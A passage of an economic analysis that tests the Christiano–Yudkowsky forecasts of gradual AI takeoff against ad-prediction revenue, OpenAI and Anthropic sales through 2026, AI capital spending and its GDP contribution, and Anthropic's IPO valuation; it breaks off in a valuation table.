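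It is harder to estimate how much machine learning added. If it added 5 percent to $300 billion, it was worth $15 billion a year, and if it added 25 percent to $400 billion, it was worth $100 billion. Five percent is close to what Netflix would lose by returning to its old algorithm. Twenty-five percent is well above what Netflix would lose without any personalization, because advertising probably depends more on prediction than video does. A single search engine that ranked ads by bid alone might lose even more. But if every company lost its models at once, total spending would fall by less, because advertisers would have few better places to go.

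Even $100 billion was only about 0.1 percent of world output in 2021. The gain in GDP could be smaller, since part of the revenue is a transfer from advertisers, as in the yarn auction. These figures exclude the consumer surplus from free services funded by advertising.

### Whether narrow machine learning counts for the gradualists

In Shulman and Yudkowsky (2021), Shulman used these businesses to object to Yudkowsky's example of companion chatbots. He argued that big technology companies already had much larger uses for AI, that they had quickly built it into their own websites and internal processes, and that regulation had not stopped them. The record supports him. A company faces little friction when it deploys AI in a product it already controls. Google did not need regulators to approve changes to its click model or customers to install them, and Netflix could release two months of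 improvements to most of its subscribers as soon as they were ready.

However, Yudkowsky had allowed for profitable uses of AI on the fringes of the economy, and better ads do little to help anyone make steel or build houses faster. He doubted that automating Amazon's warehouses would transform much, since a tenfold fall in warehouse costs wouldn't let Amazon ship ten times as many goods. Shulman answered that Amazon still had a lot of market share to take. That is a good reason to expect Amazon to grow, but sales it takes from other shops add little to total output.

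The systems' narrowness is a more serious problem for the gradualists. Anil and colleagues explain that a general language model shouldn't be expected to estimate a click rate as precisely as 15.3 percent, and that click rates keep changing as people's behavior changes. Google therefore trained a specialized model continuously on its own records of clicks. Such a model can't write a letter or fix a program, and improving it doesn't bring it closer to doing either. Its revenue is weak evidence of how much an almost-general AI would earn, which is why Christiano's later revenue test counts only large, general models. Both he and Yudkowsky also knew about Google's advertising business when they made their predictions, so its size can't show which of them was right.

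How these systems improved may be more informative than their revenue. At Google, Netflix and Meta, progress mostly came in small steps, as Christiano would expect in such well-funded fields. But the steps may also have been small because clicks and viewing choices are partly random. Even a perfect model could predict them only so well, so gains would shrink as models approached that limit. General reasoning has no known limit of this kind close to human ability, so smooth progress in ad prediction is weak evidence about the path to AGI.

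The line between narrow and general systems has also become less clear. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on a call that "three giant transformers" ran Facebook, Instagram and ad recommendations, and that Meta was working to combine them into one (Meta 2025). Transformers are the type of neural network behind chatbots. If Meta starts running its ads on a general model, people could count all its advertising revenue, now about $250 billion a year, as revenue from general AI, even though advertisers would be buying much the same thing as before. Only the improvement over the old system, such as the 2 or 3 percent increase in conversions in Meta's tests, would be general AI's contribution.

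## How much do AI companies earn from customers?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest companies that mainly sell AI models, together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of $108 billion a year, or about a third of one percent of US GDP, up from almost nothing in 2022. This revenue comes from general models, unlike Google's income from predicting clicks. Much of it comes from programming, where by early 2026 a single product was selling at eight times the rate that Christiano's 2021 guess allowed.

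### Revenue since 2022

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from people who know what it told investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports $10 billion for the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion for Anthropic and about $5.7 billion for OpenAI.

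The companies have mostly given annualized figures for earlier years. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the company's series of figures in January 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said its revenue grew about tenfold a year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for the end of 2025. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 at less than $30 million.

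| Annualized revenue, in billions | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | under $0.1 | about zero | under $0.1 |
| End of 2023 | $2 | $0.1 | $2.1 |
| End of 2024 | $6 | $1 | $7 |
| End of 2025 | over $20 | $9 | about $29 |
| First quarter of 2026, times four | $23 | $19 | $42 |
| Second quarter of 2026, times four | $27 | $46 | $73 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $40 | $68 | $108 |

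The total roughly tripled in 2024, quadrupled in 2025 and almost quadrupled again in the first nine months of 2026.

Other companies also sell AI, but they disclose too little about their AI revenue to include it here. Microsoft said in January 2025 that its AI business had passed $13 billion in annualized revenue, up 175 percent in a year. It did not separate what ordinary businesses paid for AI from what AI developers such as OpenAI paid for computing. Google said that revenue from products built on its generative models more than tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but gave no dollar figure.

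### Annualized against actual revenue

When a company grows this fast, its annualized revenue is far above what it earned over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 at an annualized $9 billion, but its revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion. It earned $1.16 billion in the first half (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), $1.4 billion in the third quarter and about $2 billion in the fourth. As a forecast for 2026, the annualized figure was far too low, since Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half alone.

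The $108 billion has the same problem. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and OpenAI's was about $22 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, their combined revenue for 2026 will be about $83 billion.

Annualized revenue also depends on which period a company scales up to a year. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reports that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion instead. Both figures can be right if OpenAI earned about $4 billion in September and about $3 billion in each of July and August.

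### Sales through partners

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. The correct figure was $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the higher figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's accounting method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Both companies sell some of their AI through cloud providers, which keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI uses net booking for certain partner sales, recording only its own share as revenue.

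Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. But adding OpenAI's $10 billion to Anthropic's $17 billion combines a net figure with a gross one. If gross booking would raise OpenAI's quarterly revenue by the same 40 percent, the two companies' sales come to about $124 billion a year instead of $108 billion. The higher number is the better estimate of what customers pay for these models, and the lower one is closer to what the developers receive.

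### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding up the "AI revenue" of every company in the supply chain gives a much larger but misleading total, because it counts some of the same money more than once. Suppose a bank buys $100 of Anthropic's Claude through a cloud provider. The provider keeps $20, and Anthropic pays it $50 for computing. The provider then spends $25 on chips that wear out within the year.

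| | Revenue | Purchases from the others | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Cloud provider | $70 | $25 | $45 |
| Chip maker | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| Total | $195 | $95 | $100 |

The bank paid $100, but the three companies report $195 of revenue. Only their value added sums to $100. Real chip sales distort the revenue total even more, because cloud providers buy chips years ahead of demand. Nvidia's data-center sales, which were mostly capital spending by the buyers, came to about $51 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic were then earning from customers.

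Anthropic's value added is much smaller than its revenue. According to Sacra, its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times what it spent on computing and infrastructure, so it spent about $9.9 billion. That leaves at most about $7 billion of value added, before subtracting the cloud providers' commissions.

AI companies also buy from one another. Augment cites a contract under which Anthropic reportedly pays xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $1.25 billion a month for computing. Counting that as AI revenue for xAI means counting money that Anthropic's customers or investors have already supplied. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest investors and the largest counterparties for its revenue. They invest in Anthropic, sell it computing, and resell Claude to their own customers.

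The revenue is still real, since the bank in the example wanted the product. Revenue from start-ups that pay for AI models with venture capital is more doubtful. It depends on what investors hope the start-ups will earn later, and would shrink if the investors lost interest. The published accounts don't show how common such payments are.

### Compared with the economy and earlier technologies

The $108 billion is about 0.34 percent of US GDP, which is about $32 trillion a year, and about 0.09 percent of gross world product, which is about $120 trillion. These ratios only give a sense of scale, because GDP counts value added rather than revenue, and the two companies sell worldwide.

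Few businesses have become this large this fast. Amazon launched its cloud business in 2006, and its annual sales didn't pass $100 billion until 2024. Relative to the size of the economy, though, the iPhone business grew at a similar pace to AI.

| | Launch | Annual sales about four years later | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's search advertising | 2000 | $3.2 billion | 0.03% |
| iPhone | 2007 | $47 billion | 0.30% |
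| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2022 | $108 billion, annualized | 0.34% |

Apple's iPhone revenue leaves out smartphones sold by other firms. On the other hand, many iPhone buyers would otherwise have bought a different phone, while hardly anybody was paying for language models before. The starting dates are also debatable. OpenAI first sold access to a language model in 2020, but *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel 2026) points out that sales of such models were close to zero even in early 2021. Counted from either date, AI revenue is exceptional for a new industry, but it is still about the same as the revenue from one very successful consumer product.

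AI companies' revenue stands out for its growth rate. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would pass 1 percent of gross world product in less than two years.

### Slower growth

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in 2026. Its revenue rose by 144 percent from the first quarter to the second and by 47 percent from the second to the third. Revenue doubles in a little over two months at the earlier rate and in more than five at the later one. OpenAI's quarterly growth sped up over the same period, from about 18 percent to nearly 50 percent. The two companies' combined revenue grew by 74 percent in the second quarter and 48 percent in the third.

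Price cuts explain a small part of Anthropic's slowdown. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and that growth would have been about 52 percent without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on competition. He writes that customers disliked several versions of Claude while OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive, and he expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If he is right, some of the slowdown came from customers switching to OpenAI, which is little evidence about demand for AI as a whole.

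OpenAI's acceleration may not have lasted either. In December 2026 Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although the company says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months are weak evidence of a slowdown. Even if annualized revenue stays at September's level, OpenAI will earn about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third.

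### Losses

OpenAI spends more than $2 for every dollar of revenue. Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes some costs, rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The excluded costs include $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

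Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blames computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Sacra estimates this cost at $5 billion. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion for a program that matches its employees' charitable donations. Excluding the program and stock-based pay, it would have kept 15 percent of its revenue as profit, down from 19 percent in the second quarter.

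Headlines about Anthropic often gave a far larger number, a net loss of $104 billion in nine months. About $94 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it hadn't paid anyone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

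OpenAI's customers presumably value its products at no less than the price, but the company's losses show that what they pay doesn't yet cover the full cost of running its current models and developing new ones. If investors stopped paying the difference, OpenAI would have to cut its spending or raise prices, and some customers would leave. Anthropic's profit in the second quarter suggests that a leading developer can cover its operating costs, but Anthropic has so far done so for only one quarter at this scale.

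### Who pays, and for what

Most of the money comes from businesses. PitchBook put their share of Anthropic's revenue at 80 percent in June 2026. OpenAI started with consumers but is shifting toward businesses. 金融界 reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of its revenue. That implies businesses accounted for about three-quarters of OpenAI's growth in the quarter. Advertising in ChatGPT, which began in February 2026, is still small. In August, OpenAI said it was on track to earn $1 billion a year from it.

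Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a fairly small number of customers. Sacra counts more than 11,900 that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they spent $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of the company's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of about $230 each.

Office workers who chat with Claude are unlikely to account for most of this revenue. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Anthropic's business subscription for anything other than coding. At that price, the 11,900 large customers would need about 2,400 such users each to spend $26.1 billion in total. Programmers can spend far more because a coding agent may work on a large program for hours, reading files,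 making changes and running tests, and the customer pays for the computing used at every step. Companies also build Claude into their own software, which can call it millions of times without anyone typing a question.

The clearest revenue figures for coding are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion within six months of its launch in 2025 and passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group. Anthropic put its total annualized revenue at $14 billion that month, so Claude Code made up about 18 percent. If it kept that share, it was earning about $12 billion a year by the third quarter. Its share may well have grown, since Brookhart and colleagues say it took the software industry by storm in 2026.

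Even this leaves out programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. It pays Anthropic and other developers for some of the models it offers, so adding its sales to theirs would again count some money twice.

### Christiano's guess about coding tools

Christiano guessed in 2021 that income from OpenAI's Codex would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. If the doubling began in 2021, the most generous reading, income would reach at most $320 million in 2026. Claude Code alone was earning about eight times that by February 2026, and perhaps nearly 40 times that by the third quarter. Income would have had to multiply by about three and a half each year to get from $10 million in late 2021 to $2.5 billion in February 2026.

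GitHub Copilot, the first product built on Codex, also outgrew Christiano's guess. It is a fairer comparison than Claude Code, which isn't Codex and makes the guess look worse because it is the most successful product. Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, went on sale in 2022. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July 2024 that it was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. That probably meant revenue of a few hundred million dollars a year, while Christiano's curve allowed at most $80 million by 2024.

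Christiano's expectation of smooth growth was more accurate than his numbers. He said that big jumps in value would surprise him, and Anthropic's total revenue had been growing fairly steadily since 2023, at about tenfold a year. Claude Code looks like a big jump because it went from nothing to $1 billion in six months, but Anthropic was already selling models to programmers before launching it. Christiano had also expected usefulness and profit to rise smoothly, in steps whose size depended on when companies chose to release something.

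Yudkowsky had said that he might be willing to bet on "literally anything else but that" against Christiano's forecast for Codex. Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would be above or below some figure, because only a large jump would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky. They never agreed on a bet. Christiano would have lost either version, but that does little to support Yudkowsky's view, which allowed for both stagnation and rapid adoption.

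## How much does AI capital spending add to economic output?

Technology companies spend far more on building AI than customers pay for it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets in 2025 and plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, over 2 percent of US GDP. After subtracting imported equipment, economists estimate that this kind of spending has added between almost nothing and about three-quarters of a percentage point to US growth in recent quarters.

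### What the largest companies spend

The four companies' spending plans for 2026 totaled about $650 billion in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The plans have since grown. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* lists $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet and $130 billion to $145 billion for Meta. Fortune put Microsoft's plan at about $170 billion in October, for a total of $715 billion to $740 billion.

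Earlier investment booms give a sense of scale, though the historical shares are rough.

| Boom | Year | Share of the country's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 6–7% |
| US electric utilities | 1920s | about 1% |
| US telecom companies | 2000 | about 1.2% |
| Four US technology companies | 2025 | about 1.3% |
| Four US technology companies | 2026, planned | about 2.3% |

AI capital spending has therefore overtaken that of telecom but is still well below that of the railways. Railways also lasted for decades, while a server may be obsolete in a few years, so a data center owner has to keep spending to maintain the same capacity.

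The totals for the four companies don't measure AI investment exactly, because they include data centers in other countries and many things unrelated to AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because Amazon also owns a large delivery network. But the totals leave out data centers that the companies rent. Meta alone has promised to pay $279 billion in future data center leases, up 53 percent from a quarter earlier.

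### How investment enters GDP

Statisticians add up GDP from what people and organizations buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because the other spending categories already include them. Suppose a company spends $100 on an American data center, $60 of it on imported chips and $40 on American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $100, but subtracting the $60 of imports removes the part Americans didn't produce, so GDP rises by $40.

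Imports of AI equipment are subtracted in calculating GDP, but the same equipment also raises investment when a company installs it, or inventories if it sits in a warehouse. The import figure alone therefore doesn't show that AI investment is holding the economy back. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, drew that conclusion after citing analysts who calculated that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026.

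Growth depends on the change in spending. If the company builds an identical data center the next year, it adds $40 to GDP again but nothing to growth. It would have to spend $200 to raise GDP by another $40. For a whole category of investment, economists use an approximation:

contribution to growth ≈ the category's share of GDP × its growth rate

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, put investment in information-processing equipment and software at about 4 percent of US GDP. If that investment grows by 25 percent in a year, it adds about one percentage point to GDP growth before subtracting imports.

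Part of the spending on imports may also pay for American work. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Asia, so the price of an imported server includes some of Nvidia's profit. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the statistics understate American output if companies don't fully record such profits as exports of services.

### Why the estimates disagree

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists choose the categories that AI companies buy most. Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board combined software, data centers, power facilities and computers, and adjusted for trade in computers. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy made a similar calculation for 2025 using a wider range of equipment. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the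 bank ING, Knightley tried several definitions of AI spending.

| Estimate | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Over 1 point in the first quarter | 0.2–0.6 point a quarter, about 20% of growth |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 point | 0.14 point |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points, 56% of growth | 0.73 point, 35% of growth |
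| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44–50% of growth | 36% of growth |

AI investment can account for a third of growth even if its net contribution is modest. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed 0.73 percentage points of the economy's 2.1 percent growth. In the previous quarter it contributed only 0.14 points, but this was about 70 percent of growth because the rest of the economy had almost stopped growing. The latest figure for total growth in that quarter is just 0.2 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

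The best-known estimate comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. He did not subtract imports, and the economy was growing at only about 1.6 percent a year. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, a Richmond Fed article (Wells 2026), repeats the 92 percent and adds that AI investment was contributing more than consumer spending. But Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports and found that consumer spending contributed more than technology investment in each of the first three quarters of 2025.

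The estimate also depends on which categories are counted. Axios' *U.S. economy grew 2% in the first quarter, helped by AI boom* (2026) gives contributions of 0.8 points for all information-processing equipment and nearly 0.6 for software, about 1.4 in total. Soto and colleagues added data centers and power facilities but got a lower figure for the same quarter, 1.18 points, because they counted only computers rather than all information-processing equipment. Knightley notes that the broader category includes medical instruments and photocopiers.

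Soto and colleagues may also have subtracted too little for imports. They scaled down the computer trade figures because families buy some imported computers, which count as consumption. For the scaling factor, they used the share of capital goods in trade in capital and consumer goods. But AI companies probably buy a larger share of imported computers than businesses do of imports in general. If the scaling factor was 60 percent, for example, removing it would raise the subtraction from 0.45 to 0.75 points and cut the net contribution from 0.73 to 0.43.

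Another approach adds up what technology industries produce, including the AI and cloud services they sell. Carpinelli and colleagues found that these industries added 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to growth in the first two quarters of 2025, about 40 percent of growth in that half-year. This is a fuller measure of the industry, but much of what it counts is ordinary computing.

None of these calculations shows how large the economy would be without the AI boom, when some of the workers and money would have gone into other projects. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data center buildout has raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported and because, in the model, the central bank raises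 interest rates in response to the extra demand, which reduces investment elsewhere.

For comparison, the net contributions that Carpinelli and colleagues and Soto and colleagues found for the five quarters to March 2026 total about 0.5 percent of GDP, after dividing the sum by four because the quarterly figures are annual rates. Furman's lower number seems to be the better estimate of how much richer the boom has made the United States so far, although it comes from a single model and leaves out any productivity gains.

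### The third quarter of 2026

In October, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter. A month later, its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.3 percent. Brown attributes the revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending.

Before the revision, the figures showed business investment rising at a 12.7 percent rate, with investment in information-processing equipment up 37.4 percent and in software up 9.6 percent (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But the economist James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), judged AI's net contribution more modest because so much of the equipment was imported. He found that a buildup of inventories made the biggest difference from the previous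 quarter.

The revision raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn finds that their contributions to growth nearly canceled out. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly American work. It also compares installed equipment with all imported computers and chips, some of which may have gone into inventories.

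EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. If Slok did not subtract imports, his estimate does not really conflict with Chinn's, since Kommersant's analysts put the imports at about 1.5 points. In that case, AI can be the fastest-growing part of American spending and still explain very little of a 4.3 percent growth rate.

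### Crowding out and borrowing

Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that data centers are now *crowding out* other American investment. When an economy is near full employment, a large new project has to take workers, materials and money from other uses.

Other investment has been weak. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) shows that business investment outside the AI-related categories is below its recent peak. According to *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026), all the growth in listed companies' capital spending since early 2024 came from companies that spoke positively about AI, and most of it came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Ma (2026) reports in *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone* that by September 2026 Americans were investing more in information-processing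 hardware than in housing.

It is harder to show that AI caused the weakness. Housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the first estimate for the third quarter, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames data centers, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right if borrowing to fund AI has pushed up interest rates.

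Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, writes that most economists blame AI for much of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in long-term government borrowing rates. He is less sure, because investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. The timing supports his doubts, since most of the past year's rise in mortgage rates came in the two months before he wrote, long after housing investment had started to fall. Knightley also mentions the high house prices left over from the pandemic, and says that factory construction fell as a federal program to support chip-making wound down.

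Baker thinks competition for real resources matters more than interest rates. Businesses in several parts of the country report that they can't find construction workers, and construction other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. He adds that deportations have made the shortage worse.

AI investment may come to depend more on borrowing. Technology companies used to pay for data centers mainly out of their profits, but Wells reports that Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025. In November 2026, Reuters reported a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. Chinn expects the companies to become more sensitive to interest rates as they borrow more. Higher rates would then slow AI investment as well as housing.

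### Higher chip prices

AI companies have also driven up the price of what they buy. Wells reports that consumer prices for memory chips rose by more than 170 percent in a year as AI developers outbid other customers, and that the manufacturer Micron decided to stop selling memory to consumers. Prices of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker. Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that higher prices for data center inputs and software have raised overall US inflation.

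Some of the growth in capital spending buys no extra computing. When Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion, it cited the cost of memory. If the whole increase went to higher prices, Amazon would pay $20 billion more for the same equipment. Statisticians remove price changes when they calculate real GDP, so the extra money would add nothing to real growth.

### Gains to chip exporters

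The $60 that leaves the United States in the data center example becomes output in other countries. Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips and assembles many of the servers. Its economy grew by more than 8 percent in 2025, its fastest growth in about 15 years, mainly because of exports of these chips and servers. In South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix produce most of the world's memory, and the country's chip exports reached a record of more than $170 billion in 2025. Its overall economy still grew by only about 1 percent that year. Carpinelli and colleagues also found large increases in server imports from Mexico and Vietnam.

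These gains matter for the dispute because Christiano's main prediction was about world output. Imports and exports cancel out worldwide, so the full $100 counts. The four companies plan to spend about $315 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, which is roughly a quarter of one percent of gross world product. Spending by other companies would raise this figure, while higher prices and crowding out would lower it.

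Capital spending of this size adds very little toward the 19 percent annual growth that Christiano's four-year doubling requires. Taiwan grew almost fast enough to double its output in eight years, but it produces less than 1 percent of the world's output, and its growth came from supplying the AI industry rather than from using AI to produce more of everything.

### Building AI versus using it

During construction, a data center adds the same amount to GDP whether or not the AI it runs later proves useful. Construction shows that companies expect AI to be valuable, but the gradualist argument also requires weaker AI systems to do useful work on a large scale before AGI.

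Some of the construction responds to current use. Kalyani and Li quote Alphabet telling investors that demand is strong from businesses that rent its computing. Carpinelli and colleagues describe existing AI data centers as broadly full, and calculate that a rack of Nvidia chips that costs about $4.5 million to install can earn $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year in rent. They conclude that sales from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did.

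That seems to overstate demand from final customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of this computing, and OpenAI pays for some of it with investors' money. Renting computers to train a new model can count as investment in research, so one speculative investment can pay for another. The two developers' revenue of $108 billion a year is about 15 percent of what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026. This comparison leaves out other AI revenue earned by Google, Meta and others, but most of the buildout still depends on future revenue.

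If the revenue doesn't arrive, Kalyani and Li expect a few very large companies to bear most of the direct cost. Furman estimates that the end of the boom would roughly reverse its effect on GDP, and would do so faster than the effect built up. So most of the economic impact of AI construction comes from spending that is a bet on AI's later impact, though this bet is better founded than one on an untested product because customers are already filling data centers.

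### Christiano's forecasts of the boom

Alphabet, Google's parent company, now has a capital budget of about $200 billion a year. That is on the scale of the hundreds of billions that Christiano imagined Google spending on automating AI research, but Alphabet's data centers also run search, advertising, video and its cloud business. Carollo and colleagues divide AI developers' own computing into research, training new models and running finished ones for customers. If a quarter of Alphabet's budget supported AI research, for example, that would be about $50 billion a year, and only some of that research would aim to automate AI research.

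He also expected AI investment to reach trillions of dollars. The four companies' capital spending will pass $1 trillion for 2025 and 2026 combined. CFO Dive cites a forecast of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2026, but forecasts this broad usually include devices and services that would have sold without AI. On a narrower count, investment has reached the high hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

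Christiano would have counted a sudden leap in AI research spending as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, so the pace of growth matters as well as the total. Carpinelli and colleagues put capital spending by a group of eight technology companies at $245 billion in 2024. The four largest spent $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend 74 to 80 percent more in 2026. Spending has grown very fast, but the growth has taken several years and several companies are competing at a similar scale, which is closer to what Christiano described.

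His prediction that a chip boom would raise the price of its inputs has also held up well, at least for memory and construction labor. That is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his view also allowed for a boom in AI chips.

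## Do high share prices count as economic impact?

The trillions of dollars at which investors value AI companies are not economic impact in themselves, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and a higher price doesn't mean that anyone has produced more. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, but it could earn enough to justify that price even if the world economy kept growing at its usual pace. Interest rates are a better guide to whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. They have risen, but they are far below where they would be if investors were confident of explosive growth.

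### What a share price measures

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Investors value a dollar due in ten years at less than a dollar today, because they have to wait for it and may never get it. The standard formula is

value = *C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *C*₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

where *C*₁ is the cash that investors expect the company to have for its owners after one year, *C*₂ after two years, and so on. The discount rate *r* is the annual return they demand. At 8 percent, $100 due in ten years is worth $46 today, and at 12 percent it is worth $32. As *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out, the same revenue growth can therefore justify very different valuations.

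### Working backwards from Anthropic's price

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17. The closing price implies a value of about $1.75 trillion on the same share count. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value for that price, possibly because it leaves out shares that employees and lenders can still claim. On the higher count, the offering covered only about 5 percent of the company. The rest of the $1.75 trillion is the market price multiplied by shares that Anthropic did not offer.

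To see what that price requires, suppose Anthropic pays its owners nothing for nine years. From the tenth year it pays out all its profit, which then grows by 3 percent a year forever. The formula becomes

value = profit in year 10 / ((*r* − 0.03) × (1 + *r*)⁹)

Starting from revenue of about $68 billion a year, the price requires the following:

| | 8% discount rate | 12% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
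| Profit in year 10 | $175 billion | $437 billion |
| Revenue in year 10, if 25% of it is profit | $700 billion | $1.75 trillion |
| Revenue growth per year | 26% | 38% |
| Revenue in year 10, if 40% of it is profit | $437 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Revenue growth per year | 20% | 32% |

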